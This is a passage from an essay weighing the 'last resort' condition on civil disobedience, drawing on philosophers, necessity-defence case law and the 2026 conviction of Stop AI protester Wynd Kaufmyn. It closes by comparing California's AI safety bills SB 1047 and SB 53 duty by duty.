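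Raz accepted that particular acts of disobedience can still be justified in a liberal state, but only if they serve a good cause. Years of failed petitions don't give anyone a right to break the law for a bad one.

David Lefkowitz, another philosopher, replies that democracies have to cut debates short to decide anything. The losing side might have won with more time or money, so its defeat is partly bad luck. Lefkowitz concludes that the right to participate should include a right to keep contesting the result through suitably restrained disobedience, which he thinks would reduce the role of luck. It may not, because disobedience also favours the lucky, namely groups whose members can live with a criminal record and whose protests happen to suit television.

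Bertrand Russell's complaint about the media is harder to dismiss. He thought that the people who control newspapers and broadcasting give unpopular views little space unless their supporters do something sensational. If he was right, the legal right to participate is worth less than it appears. Raz's argument applies only to states that protect participation adequately, and a real state may do so only for some citizens or on some issues.

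Kimberley Brownlee bases the right to disobey on sincere conviction rather than political participation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, this right covers civil disobedience whether or not it is justified, so it can't depend on protesters having tried lawful means first. But having the right to disobey doesn't make disobedience justified, and Brownlee does call for restraint when discussing justification. Brownlee wants the law to accept a necessity defence for civil disobedience that is a "reasonable and parsimonious response" to threats to basic needs. As in the ethics of self-defence, this presumably rules out breaking in when a phone call would have met the need.

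### King on negotiation and delay

Lawful methods take time, and the people who ask for patience are often not the ones who suffer from the delay. King (1963) wrote *Letter from Birmingham Jail* in reply to fellow clergymen who had called the civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, "unwise and untimely". He listed four steps in any non-violent campaign: collecting facts to find out whether there is an injustice, negotiation, "self purification", and direct action.

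King then wrote that Black leaders had tried to negotiate with the city's leaders, who consistently refused to do so in good faith. In September 1962, local merchants promised to remove humiliating racial signs from their stores, and the Alabama Christian Movement for Human Rights agreed to stop all demonstrations. The merchants took down a few signs but soon put them back. The organisers held workshops in which volunteers asked themselves whether they could accept blows without retaliating. They also postponed the protests until after the March 1963 mayoral election, and then until after the run-off, so that nobody could use the demonstrations to cloud the issues.

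This was a serious attempt at lawful persuasion, but other lawful means remained. Birmingham had just elected a new mayor, Albert Boutwell, and critics asked why King wouldn't give his administration time to act. King answered that Boutwell was gentler than the defeated candidate, Bull Connor, but was still a segregationist and would not act without pressure. He wrote that Black Americans had heard "Wait" for years, and that it had almost always meant "Never".

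In the letter, that line follows an account of failed talks, a moratorium and two postponements, though on its own it sounds like a rejection of the idea that lawful efforts must come first. King objected to waiting without end, and the evidence that waiting had failed was visible in Birmingham's shops. He meant even direct action to lead back to negotiation, by creating a crisis that the city could not ignore.

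King could have been wrong about Boutwell, who had hardly had a chance to do anything. Defenders of lawful priority worry about this kind of error, but here the two possible errors were very unequal. If King was wrong, the demonstrations happened some months earlier than necessary, whereas if the clergymen were wrong, people who had by King's count already waited more than 340 years would have to keep waiting.

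The appeal to fair terms among citizens was weaker still in Birmingham. Citizens may owe each other patience when they lose a vote, but Alabama kept Black citizens off the electoral roll. King noted that some counties with a Black majority did not have a single registered Black voter. Advice to try lawful means first is also not much use when opponents can decide what is lawful, as officials in Birmingham could. Police had arrested King for parading without a permit. He considered that kind of rule fair in itself but thought the authorities were using it to preserve segregation.

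Protesters who can vote, march and publish can't rely on the part of Martin Luther King Jr.'s argument that depends on being denied those rights, but they can still cite broken promises, as he did, if they can show who broke them.

Candice Delmas's view is more radical. Philosophers usually base the duty to obey the law on principles such as fairness or the duty to rescue people in danger. Delmas argues that under unjust conditions these same principles require people to resist, sometimes by covert or otherwise "uncivil" means, and that bystanders must therefore justify doing nothing. King made a similar complaint about the "appalling silence of the good people".

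Delmas's argument usefully corrects a debate that mostly puts the burden of justification on protesters, but a duty to resist leaves the choice of means open. If a lawsuit would end the injustice as quickly as a sit-in, filing it fulfils the duty and spares other people the disruption. The argument also assumes the injustice is real, but protesters can act only on their belief that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who have recently disobeyed anti-discrimination laws and coronavirus rules, and many of them were presumably just as sure that they had a duty to resist.

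### Issues that never reach the agenda

King was defending basic rights, which no majority may take away. Many later protests were about matters a majority is normally entitled to decide, such as wars, nuclear weapons and trade. In *Democratic Disobedience*, Markovits (2005) concedes that breaking the law over such policies has "a taint of autocracy", but argues that it can serve democracy by reopening a question that ordinary politics keeps closed.

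Markovits thinks democracies have to be somewhat resistant to change. Citizens who lose a vote can still regard the result as partly theirs because the process made everyone argue, compromise and build coalitions. But the same inertia can protect policies the public would no longer choose. Sometimes a faction exploits it, as Southern Democrats did when they used their dominance of the House Rules Committee to keep civil rights bills from reaching the floor for many years.

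In other cases nobody is to blame for the public's failure to reconsider a policy. Markovits compares the public to someone who has decided to eat out and stops thinking about the cost until the luxury of the dining room brings it back to mind. People couldn't plan anything if they constantly reconsidered every decision, so they sometimes need a jolt to make them reconsider one. The same is true of the public, and Markovits argues that no constitution can provide a lawful jolt for every case. The need for disobedience grows with political inertia, so the case for it is stronger in the United States than in Britain, where changing the law is easier.

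In Markovits's view, a losing side can't call its defeat a failure of democracy just because it lost or because most people want the change. In a typical failure, a proposal has significant public support, but no major party adopts it, the mainstream press ignores it, and legal protest doesn't change this. So Markovits has a last-resort condition too, but it concerns whether legal protest works and doesn't require protesters to try every form of it.

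Markovits also limits what protesters may do. They may force the public to reconsider a policy, but not to reach a particular answer. Once the public has reconsidered, the justification for breaking the law expires, even if the policy stays. For example, he thinks both parties had kept the Vietnam War off the agenda and the government had been dishonest about it. In a Gallup poll from March 1967, 65% of respondents didn't believe the administration was telling Americans all they should know. Opposition to the war entered mainstream party politics in the 1968 election. On this theory, protesters could then no longer justify breaking the law by saying they were shut out of politics, although the war continued for years.

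Critics of civil disobedience have called it a kind of "blackmail" by a minority that refuses to accept a democratic result. Markovits largely avoids this charge, because his account requires protesters to accept whatever the public eventually decides. That is a lot to ask, since most people who break the law over a policy want the policy changed and would not be satisfied with a debate they lost.

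Forcing an issue on to the agenda is also unfair to other campaigners. Legislatures and newspapers have limited time, so a group that breaks the law to get their attention may displace law-abiding groups whose causes are equally neglected. A group can also mistake being unpopular for being excluded, a confusion close to the one Walzer saw in militants. Markovits admits that the two can't be told apart precisely. Serious lawful campaigning is one of the few ways to distinguish them, because if people hear the case and remain indifferent, the group probably wasn't excluded from the agenda. This may be the best argument for trying lawful means first, and it works even for someone who sees nothing wrong with breaking the law in itself.

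### Last resort as a presumption

Together, these objections rule out an absolute requirement to try lawful means first, but not a presumption in favour of doing so, and "presumption" is Rawls's own word for the condition. Jubb thinks critics are wrong to accuse Rawls of allowing disobedience only as a coordinated last resort, and that his theory is, if anything, too permissive. Rawls saw "no difficulty" about militant action and resistance as such when people want to transform or overturn a corrupt system instead of correcting a nearly just one. The philosopher David Lyons similarly argues that there was no moral presumption in favour of obeying the law in places like the segregated American South or British-ruled India.

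Where the presumption in favor of lawful efforts applies, people who break the law before trying to persuade anyone owe others a reason. Good reasons include exclusion from the vote, a record of broken promises, harm that would occur before a lawful remedy could arrive, and a lawful option that would hurt more people than breaking the law would. A weaker reason will do if the protest is brief and bothers few outsiders.

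The presumption can also return after protesters have overcome it. In the early 1960s, leaders of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament refused to break the law because they thought it undemocratic to force a minority view on the government. Markovits considers this a mistake, since the debate about nuclear weapons had never reached the general public. In the 1980s the campaign endorsed civil disobedience against new NATO missiles. The Labour Party adopted the campaign's policy of unilateral disarmament for the 1983 election and lost badly, and the missiles still arrived. Markovits counts this as a kind of success, because the Conservative government had to defend its policy in public. But the voters had then considered the question, so anyone who kept breaking the law to stop the missiles needed a different justification, such as a claim that the weapons violated basic rights.

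## How do courts decide whether a lawful alternative remained?

Courts apply their own version of the last-resort condition when a protester pleads necessity. The defendant usually admits the act, so much of the argument is about whether a lawful act would have worked instead. Judges disagree about which lawful acts count as alternatives, and they often decide the question themselves, so the jury never considers it.

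### The elements of the defence

In October 1977, protesters blocked the gate of the Vermont Yankee nuclear power plant, which had shut down for refuelling, to stop workers from getting in and restarting it. Prosecutors charged them with trespass, and they pleaded necessity. In *State v. Warshow* (1979), the Vermont Supreme Court gave the defence four requirements:

- There must be an emergency that the defendant did not cause.
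- The emergency must be "so imminent and compelling" that the defendant can reasonably expect harm to themselves or to the people they are protecting.
- There must be "no reasonable opportunity to avoid the injury without doing the criminal act".
- The threatened injury must be serious enough to outweigh the crime.

The protesters lost because the majority found no imminent danger. It considered radiation and nuclear waste long-term hazards and a nuclear accident too speculative, so it didn't have to decide whether lawful opposition to the plant gave the protesters a reasonable opportunity to avoid the harm. Justice Hill agreed with the result, but on the ground that the legislature had already chosen to allow nuclear power. Justice Billings dissented and would have let the jury hear the evidence of danger.

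A blockade in San Francisco comes under California law, which divides the defence into more elements. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), lists six. Defendants must have acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to themselves or someone else. They must have had "no adequate legal alternative", and their acts must not have created a greater danger than the one they avoided. They must actually have believed that the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed so in the same circumstances. Finally, they must not have contributed substantially to the emergency.

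Some of these elements are easy to prove for someone who blocks an AI company's door. Few people doubt that Stop AI's members are sincere, and they didn't build the models. Sitting in a doorway is not very dangerous, although chaining a door shut could be if anyone inside needed to get out. It is hard to prove that there was an emergency, that no alternative remained and that the defendant's belief was reasonable. Unusually, the defendant has to prove each element here, but only has to show that it is more likely true than not.

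A judge will read out this instruction only if there is substantial evidence for the defence. LexPlug's *People v. Miceli*, a summary of a California appeal, gives a non-political example. Joseph Miceli suspected that a neighbour was supplying drugs to Miceli's partner and thought this endangered her life. The appeal court held that defendants in this position aren't entitled to the instruction unless they show they had no adequate legal alternative, such as calling the police.

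Building superintelligence is not a crime, so a protester cannot call the authorities to stop it. This helps the protester, because the most obvious lawful alternative is missing. But a prosecutor can reply that the protester's real dispute is with the legislature, which could make it a crime but hasn't.

Whether a lawful alternative remained depends partly on how imminent the harm was. If a harm is ten years away, there is normally time to petition, sue or vote. But a distant harm can still leave no lawful alternative if the last chance to prevent it comes much sooner. Courts have excused sailors who mutinied because their ship was not seaworthy. Such a crew acts well before anyone drowns, because once the ship is sinking it is too late to stay in port. AI protesters could say they are in the same position, but they would have to explain why a particular day was the last chance to act, or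 close to it, which is harder than showing that the danger is real.

### When Congress could still act

*United States v. Schoon* (1991) is the best-known American decision against protesters who plead necessity. On 4 December 1989, Gregory Schoon and about 30 other people entered a federal tax office in Tucson, Arizona. They chanted that American tax dollars should not go to El Salvador, threw fake blood around the lobby and refused a police order to leave. At trial, Schoon offered evidence about conditions in El Salvador to show that the protest was necessary to prevent more violence there. The judge refused to admit it, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers the western states, upheld the ruling.

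The appeal judges thought that Schoon failed the ordinary elements of the defence, which was enough to decide the appeal. Two of the three also adopted a general rule that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience. In their terms, civil disobedience is direct when protesters break the law they oppose, as Black customers did when they sat at segregated lunch counters, and indirect when they break some other law. The protest was indirect because Schoon had no objection to the rules against obstructing a tax office.

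Congress had approved the policy on El Salvador, and the majority held that a constitutional policy properly enacted by Congress cannot count as a legal harm. The majority also doubted that this kind of protest could prevent any harm by itself, since a protest with fake blood in Tucson could save people in El Salvador only if Congress then changed the policy.

The argument about alternatives was the most sweeping. The majority reasoned that people can always lawfully try to persuade Congress to change a policy, and concluded that in these cases legal alternatives "will never be deemed exhausted".

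This is strict exhaustion, which nobody can satisfy. Rawls rejected strict exhaustion for that reason, while the *Schoon* majority used the same reason to reject the defence. The majority didn't ask how likely Congress was to listen, so even a bill with no chance of passing in time would count as a lawful alternative.

The rule has a decent justification, but it mostly concerns how courts should work. If juries could acquit protesters whenever they thought appealing to Congress was hopeless, jurors in each protest trial would in effect be voting on foreign policy or abortion, and the results would vary from one courtroom to the next. Opponents of abortion could also point to a long history of failed appeals. A judge can reasonably refuse to hold such trials without believing that another letter to Congress would have worked.

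Some of *Schoon* fits AI badly. Congress has not adopted a policy that companies should build superintelligence, so it is less clear that the law has accepted the danger. A blockade that stopped dangerous work would also succeed without persuading anyone in the federal government. But the argument about alternatives applies in full, because Congress could ban frontier AI development at any time. Stop AI's blockades were indirect under *Schoon* because its members broke trespass laws they did not object to, even though the blockades took place at the offices of the company they feared.

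*Schoon* doesn't bind California's state courts, where prosecutors charge people who block doors in San Francisco. One of the three Ninth Circuit judges who decided the case, Ferdinand Fernandez, agreed that Schoon should lose but doubted that earlier decisions allowed an absolute rule.

### When the alternative has to be a real one

The Washington Supreme Court took a very different approach in 2021. George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, had stood on railway tracks in Spokane in 2016 to protest against trains carrying coal and oil. Prosecutors charged him with trespassing and obstructing a train. The trial judge was willing to let a jury consider a necessity defense, but prosecutors asked higher courts to stop this, arguing that Taylor had lawful ways to campaign about climate change.

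Taylor offered evidence of having tried such methods without success. The state's Supreme Court held that this was enough for a jury to decide whether any reasonable legal alternative remained. The ruling treated futility as a question of fact and let protesters try to prove it, whereas under *Schoon* no evidence would help them. The court did not acquit Taylor or find that lawful climate campaigning was futile.

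The idea is older than climate protest. In *United States v. Gant* (1982), a case about a convicted felon with a gun, a federal appeal court gave defendants three ways to deal with a lawful alternative. They could show that they had tried it, that they had no time to try it, or that "a history of futile attempts" had revealed that it was no use. (Guns and prison escapes are still where much of the law on necessity comes from. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* (2025), its model jury instruction, has an extra element just for escapes.)

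California has a similar formula for prisoners who escape because someone is threatening them. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2764. Escape* (2025), they can show either that they had no time to complain to the authorities or that "a history of complaints that were not acted on" made further complaints seem pointless. The second option is very close to Rawls's good-faith-attempt reading. The first is closer to the reasonable-alternative reading, because it doesn't require prisoners to have tried anything.

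Futility can also matter outside escape cases. *P. v. Pettway CA3*, a California appeal decision, quotes an earlier ruling that necessity can apply where there is no time to turn to the authorities or "such resort would be futile". Together with the word "adequate" in the general instruction, this gives a protester in San Francisco some basis for arguing that the remaining lawful channels were futile or inadequate. The imaginary campaigners with two failed audit bills could argue that those defeats showed the legislature was closed to them, although a jury might decide that two defeats are too few to show that.

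It is easier for escaped prisoners than for political campaigners to show that lawful channels failed. A warden has a duty to protect inmates, so the system has failed when a prisoner complains and the warden does nothing, but a legislature that rejects a bill may just disagree with it. Courts that accept evidence of futility still need a way to tell these situations apart, and the formulas don't provide one.

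### Planning a protest and claiming an emergency

California judges can be as strict as the *Schoon* majority without adopting its rule. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025) is a transcript from the trial of Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist who had helped remove animals from farms. The judge ruled that necessity covers harm to people, not animals, which defeated most of the defence's case. Hsiung's side had also argued that salmonella at an egg farm threatened human health, and the judge's answer to this matters more for AI protesters.

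The judge said that people who believed contaminated eggs were about to leave the farm might have stopped the trucks until a regulator could intercept them. Hsiung's group instead removed animals because the animals were suffering. One of Hsiung's filings described the aim as "exposing the farm's practices", which suggested to the judge that the activists wanted publicity and some later action by regulators. The judge considered general evidence about salmonella in the United States to be about policy, and said "we are not doing a trial on policy". The judge also saw "some inherent conflict" between claiming an immediate emergency and organising an event to respond to it.

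The last point is weaker than it looks. Planning shows that the activists had some time, so it is fair to ask what lawful steps they took, but it doesn't show that any lawful step would have worked. The point about the trucks is much better because it tests whether the defendants did what people would do if they were really trying to stop the harm they described.

An appeal court later found a different error in Hsiung's trial. Some crimes, such as trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, require a particular intention. According to Notice Registry, a site that tracks court filings, the court decided that an honest belief that necessity made the act legal can mean the defendant lacked that intention, even if the belief was wrong. The trial court should have let the jury consider evidence of what Hsiung believed, including legal opinions. This gives protesters a second and easier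 argument, because they don't have to prove that no adequate alternative existed.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI first expected to test the defence in January 2025. It announced that Kirchner and Reichstadter would go on trial over three protests from September and October 2024, two at an OpenAI entrance and one that blocked a road. They would argue that their actions were justified because OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone". They kept protesting while the charges were pending, and the case that reached a jury in June 2026 was about the blockade of 22 February 2025.

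The events of that morning were largely undisputed. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), protesters chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, was among those who refused. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* adds that the protest took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed.

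Both details are bad for a necessity defence. If the protesters wanted attention, they could have protested legally on the pavement a few feet away, and it is hard to call that inadequate without claiming that an arrest was part of the message. If they wanted to stop OpenAI from building something lethal, protesting on the pavement would not have done so, but locking a closed office on a Saturday was unlikely to either. Reichstadter told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives", but the judge in Hsiung's case would probably have asked why they then chose a day when the office was closed.

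KQED also reported that the defendants readily admitted the blockade and were going to court to raise awareness. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time in history that a jury of "normal people" was asked about the threat of extinction. In November 2025, a member of the defence team served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Altman's lawyers tried to have it thrown out. On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial.

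The court quashed the subpoena in December. When the trial began on 1 June 2026, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the defence hoped to reissue it, and that Altman's evidence would be "more than appropriate" if the judge allowed the necessity defence. Altman has said publicly that AI could end very badly, and repeating this under oath might have helped to show that the danger was serious, but it would have done little to show that Kaufmyn had no lawful way to respond.

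Kaufmyn's own account of the danger had a similar gap. Before the trial, she spoke of a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years" and asked people to imagine what they would do if they believed that. That is long enough to lobby for a bill or support a candidate, so a court would want to know why those options were inadequate, even if many people would sympathise with her fear. Stop AI had also planned to rely on harms that were already happening, and Kaufmyn later listed some of them from jail, including surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. Present harms make it easier to show an emergency, but they tend to make it harder to show that no alternative remained, because people can report an existing harm to a regulator or sue over it.

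The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the first count "because of first amendment issues", Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told the local press. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* also reports the sentence: 14 days in jail, fines and fees that Kaufmyn could work off with 128 hours of community service, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

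Reports of Kaufmyn's jail term differ because each day in jail counts as two. She expected to serve seven days of her 14-day term, starting on 14 August 2026, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes it as a seven-day term. She may be the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI. News outlets widely called her the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had already spent time in a San Francisco jail in December 2025 while awaiting trial.

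### Did the jury consider necessity?

Public reports don't make clear whether Begert let the jury consider the necessity defence, or on what ground he ruled. The prosecutor's announcement doesn't mention the defence. The available evidence weakly suggests that the jury considered it.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, and Kaufmyn said his testimony made the verdict surprising. The judge probably allowed some discussion of AI risk, since there would otherwise have been little reason to let Russell testify. The Israeli news site ynet reported in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) ("First in the World") that the jury was not convinced that fear of AI justified breaking the law, which suggests that someone asked the jury that question.

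Neither piece of evidence is strong. A reporter who knew only what Kaufmyn had argued and how the trial ended could have written ynet's sentence. Russell's evidence might have been relevant to Kaufmyn's intentions, as in Hsiung's appeal, even without an instruction on necessity. The length of the trial is also inconclusive. Kaufmyn had guessed that it would last about ten days with the defence and less without it, and the verdict was public by the ninth day.

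If Begert refused the instruction, the jury mainly decided whether Kaufmyn had done things she admitted doing, and the case shows what one judge thought of the defence. If he gave it, the jury heard Russell, a leading expert on the dangers of AI, and still found that Kaufmyn had not proved every element. But juries don't give reasons, so this one might have accepted everything Russell said about AI and convicted because the office was closed, or because of the pavement.

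### Why the conviction doesn't settle the moral question

The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said that the verdict sent "a resounding message" against protesters who endanger public safety as a means to an end. That overstates the significance of four misdemeanour convictions for sitting in front of a locked door. The political theorist Markus Holdo argues the opposite in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026), writing that many people think Kaufmyn did what all citizens should be doing. Holdo quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who called the trial farcical because a 69-year-old woman went to jail for a non-violent protest while the heads of AI companies, who admit that their products might cause extinction, did not.

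Tegmark's comparison is a good argument that the law has a gap. It doesn't show that Kaufmyn's blockade was justified, since chaining a door on a Saturday may do nothing to close that gap.

A court can also be right to convict someone who acted well. Judges have to consider what later defendants will claim, which gives them reasons for strict rules about imminence and alternatives that have little to do with the person in front of them. The distinction in *Schoon* between direct and indirect civil disobedience shows how much such rules can differ from morality. Martin Luther King Jr. paraded without a permit to oppose segregation, not permit rules. On a strict reading, that would probably make the parade indirect civil disobedience, and necessity would be no defence, but few people would conclude that he should not have marched.

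An acquittal would have settled just as little. Jurors sometimes acquit because they like a defendant, and a verdict in one trial doesn't bind the next court, so Stop AI could not have won the general freedom it had hoped for to keep blocking doors.

The trial did leave behind some evidence about lawful alternatives, though it came from outside the courtroom. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, broadcast while Kaufmyn was in jail, followed her recorded statement with an interview with Connor Leahy of the lobbying group ControlAI. Leahy said that most people he spoke to in Congress had not heard about the danger and were often very concerned once they had. If that is right, many legislators were uninformed rather than immovable in August 2026, which is awkward for anyone claiming a history of futile attempts. (Leahy lobbies for a living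 and has a reason to think that it works.)

Kaufmyn seems to have been moving in the same direction. After the sentencing, she told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was turning its attention from company executives to San Francisco's elected supervisors, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She was especially hopeful about the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, who had once come to her divorce party.

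## What did the campaign for state AI safety laws win and lose?

A state law that AI safety campaigners helped to create limits what San Francisco's supervisors can do to fulfil Kaufmyn's hopes. SB 53, a 2025 law sponsored by three advocacy groups, overrides any city or county rule made since the start of that year that specifically regulates how frontier AI developers manage catastrophic risk. The supervisors can still criticise OpenAI or write to the state government, but they probably can't ban the company's work on the ground that it might kill everyone. Within California, that decision belongs to the state legislature and the governor, whom campaigners have been lobbying for safety rules since early 2024.

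The campaign has had some success. In 2024, no state had a law on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, and now California, New York and Illinois each have one. But all three laws are weaker than the first such bill that California's legislature passed.

### The duties in SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, several times as many as GPT-4. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification cost more than $10 million. Hardly any start-up or university could spend that much.

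The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

SB 1047 would have imposed some duties before training began. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for danger and when it would shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have read the whole plan, and the public could have read a redacted version. The plan would also have had to cover the risk of someone using the model to create another large model in a dangerous way. That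 is close to recursive self-improvement, which the protesters outside Anthropic want to ban, but the bill would only have made companies plan for it.

The most powerful clause would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything besides training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, and companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to find out who their biggest customers were and what those customers were doing.

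The bill's liability rules were narrower than the term suggests, because only the attorney general could sue under it. For a first violation, a developer could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations up to 30%. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. But these fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or was an imminent threat to public safety. A company that merely failed to publish its safety plan risked a court order but no set fine.

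### Lobbying and the August amendments

OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill, Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. So did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, and business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce. Supporters included advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field.

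Anthropic took a position in between. It asked for changes in July 2024, and Wiener accepted several of them in August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the last two amended versions to 19 and 22 August, days before the final votes.

Supporters gave up a lot in the amendments. Wiener dropped a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and settled for a nine-member board with fewer powers. He removed criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety. Instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, developers would only have to take "reasonable care", a more familiar and more forgiving legal standard. The rule that the attorney general could seek fines only after harm or an imminent threat also dates from that month. After these concessions, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. OpenAI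 still opposed the bill.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate and was six short in the Assembly. Legislators didn't try, and the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy still lists the veto as awaiting consideration in the Senate. (They had not overridden any governor in more than forty years, so this says little about SB 1047 in particular.)

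These votes matter for the good-faith-attempt reading because Rawls describes protesters whom legislators ignore. The campaign for SB 1047 instead persuaded large majorities in both chambers of the legislature in California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, though it failed to persuade the governor.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

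Newsom's veto message was more favorable to regulation than veto messages usually are. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, rejected the idea that there was "no problem here to solve", and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

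Newsom pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and took this as a reason to regulate carefully. Three of the bill's supporters, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, cited the same 32 companies in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that the veto was a setback for the whole world. CalChamber (2024), the state's Chamber of Commerce, thanked Newsom and said that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

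Senator Scott Wiener complained that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and that their voluntary promises were unenforceable.

Newsom's objection about model size is hard to take entirely at face value, because the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That law also exempts companies with modest revenues from most of its duties, so it does even less about small, dangerous models. A charitable explanation is that a disclosure law covering the wrong models mainly wastes some paperwork, whereas a badly aimed ban on releases could keep a useful product off the market. Model size may also never have been the decisive issue, and Newsom may have worried more about driving companies away. He mentioned the danger of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public in his message, but it doesn't show how much weight he gave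 that danger.

### From the expert report to SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom also announced a group of experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails". The group included Fei-Fei Li, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported, so a critic of SB 1047 helped write the advice on what should replace it. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and governments get enough information to check them.

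Within weeks, Wiener rebuilt SB 53, a narrower bill he already had before the legislature, around that advice. His amendments, announced on 9 July, would make the largest AI companies disclose their safety practices (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Anthropic endorsed the amended bill and OpenAI opposed it. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*), almost the same margin as for SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

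The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they identify catastrophic risks, what they do about them, and how they protect their models from theft. Developers must follow their frameworks and can be fined for breaking them.

This partly addresses Wiener's complaint about unenforceable promises. When PauseAI UK accused Google DeepMind of failing to uphold its safety commitments, it could only embarrass the company. A company that breaks its published framework can now be taken to court in California. But each company decides what its framework contains and can loosen it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

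The table compares the two bills duty by duty.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, but most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Softened |
| Safety plan | Required before training, and must meet a standard of reasonable care | Published framework that describes the company's own approach | Softened |
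| Planning for models that help create new models | Required | Not mentioned, though the framework must cover risks from internal use | Softened |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required before training | None | Dropped |
| Ban on use or release at unreasonable risk | Yes | None | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the company must describe how it uses outside assessors | Dropped |
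| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Softened |
| Public report on each new model | None | Required at or before release | Added |
| Updates on risks from internal use | Part of a yearly compliance statement | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Strengthened |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees generally, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of safety incidents | Softened |
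| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm | Softened for serious cases |
| Damages | Attorney general could seek them, including punitive damages | None | Dropped |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Required | None | Dropped |
| New oversight board | Nine members | None | Dropped |
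| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Kept |

SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in a few places. A company that publishes no safety framework can be fined $1 million even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 1047 set no fine for this. SB 53 also requires companies to publish a report when they release a model, which is when people most want to know what they have tested.

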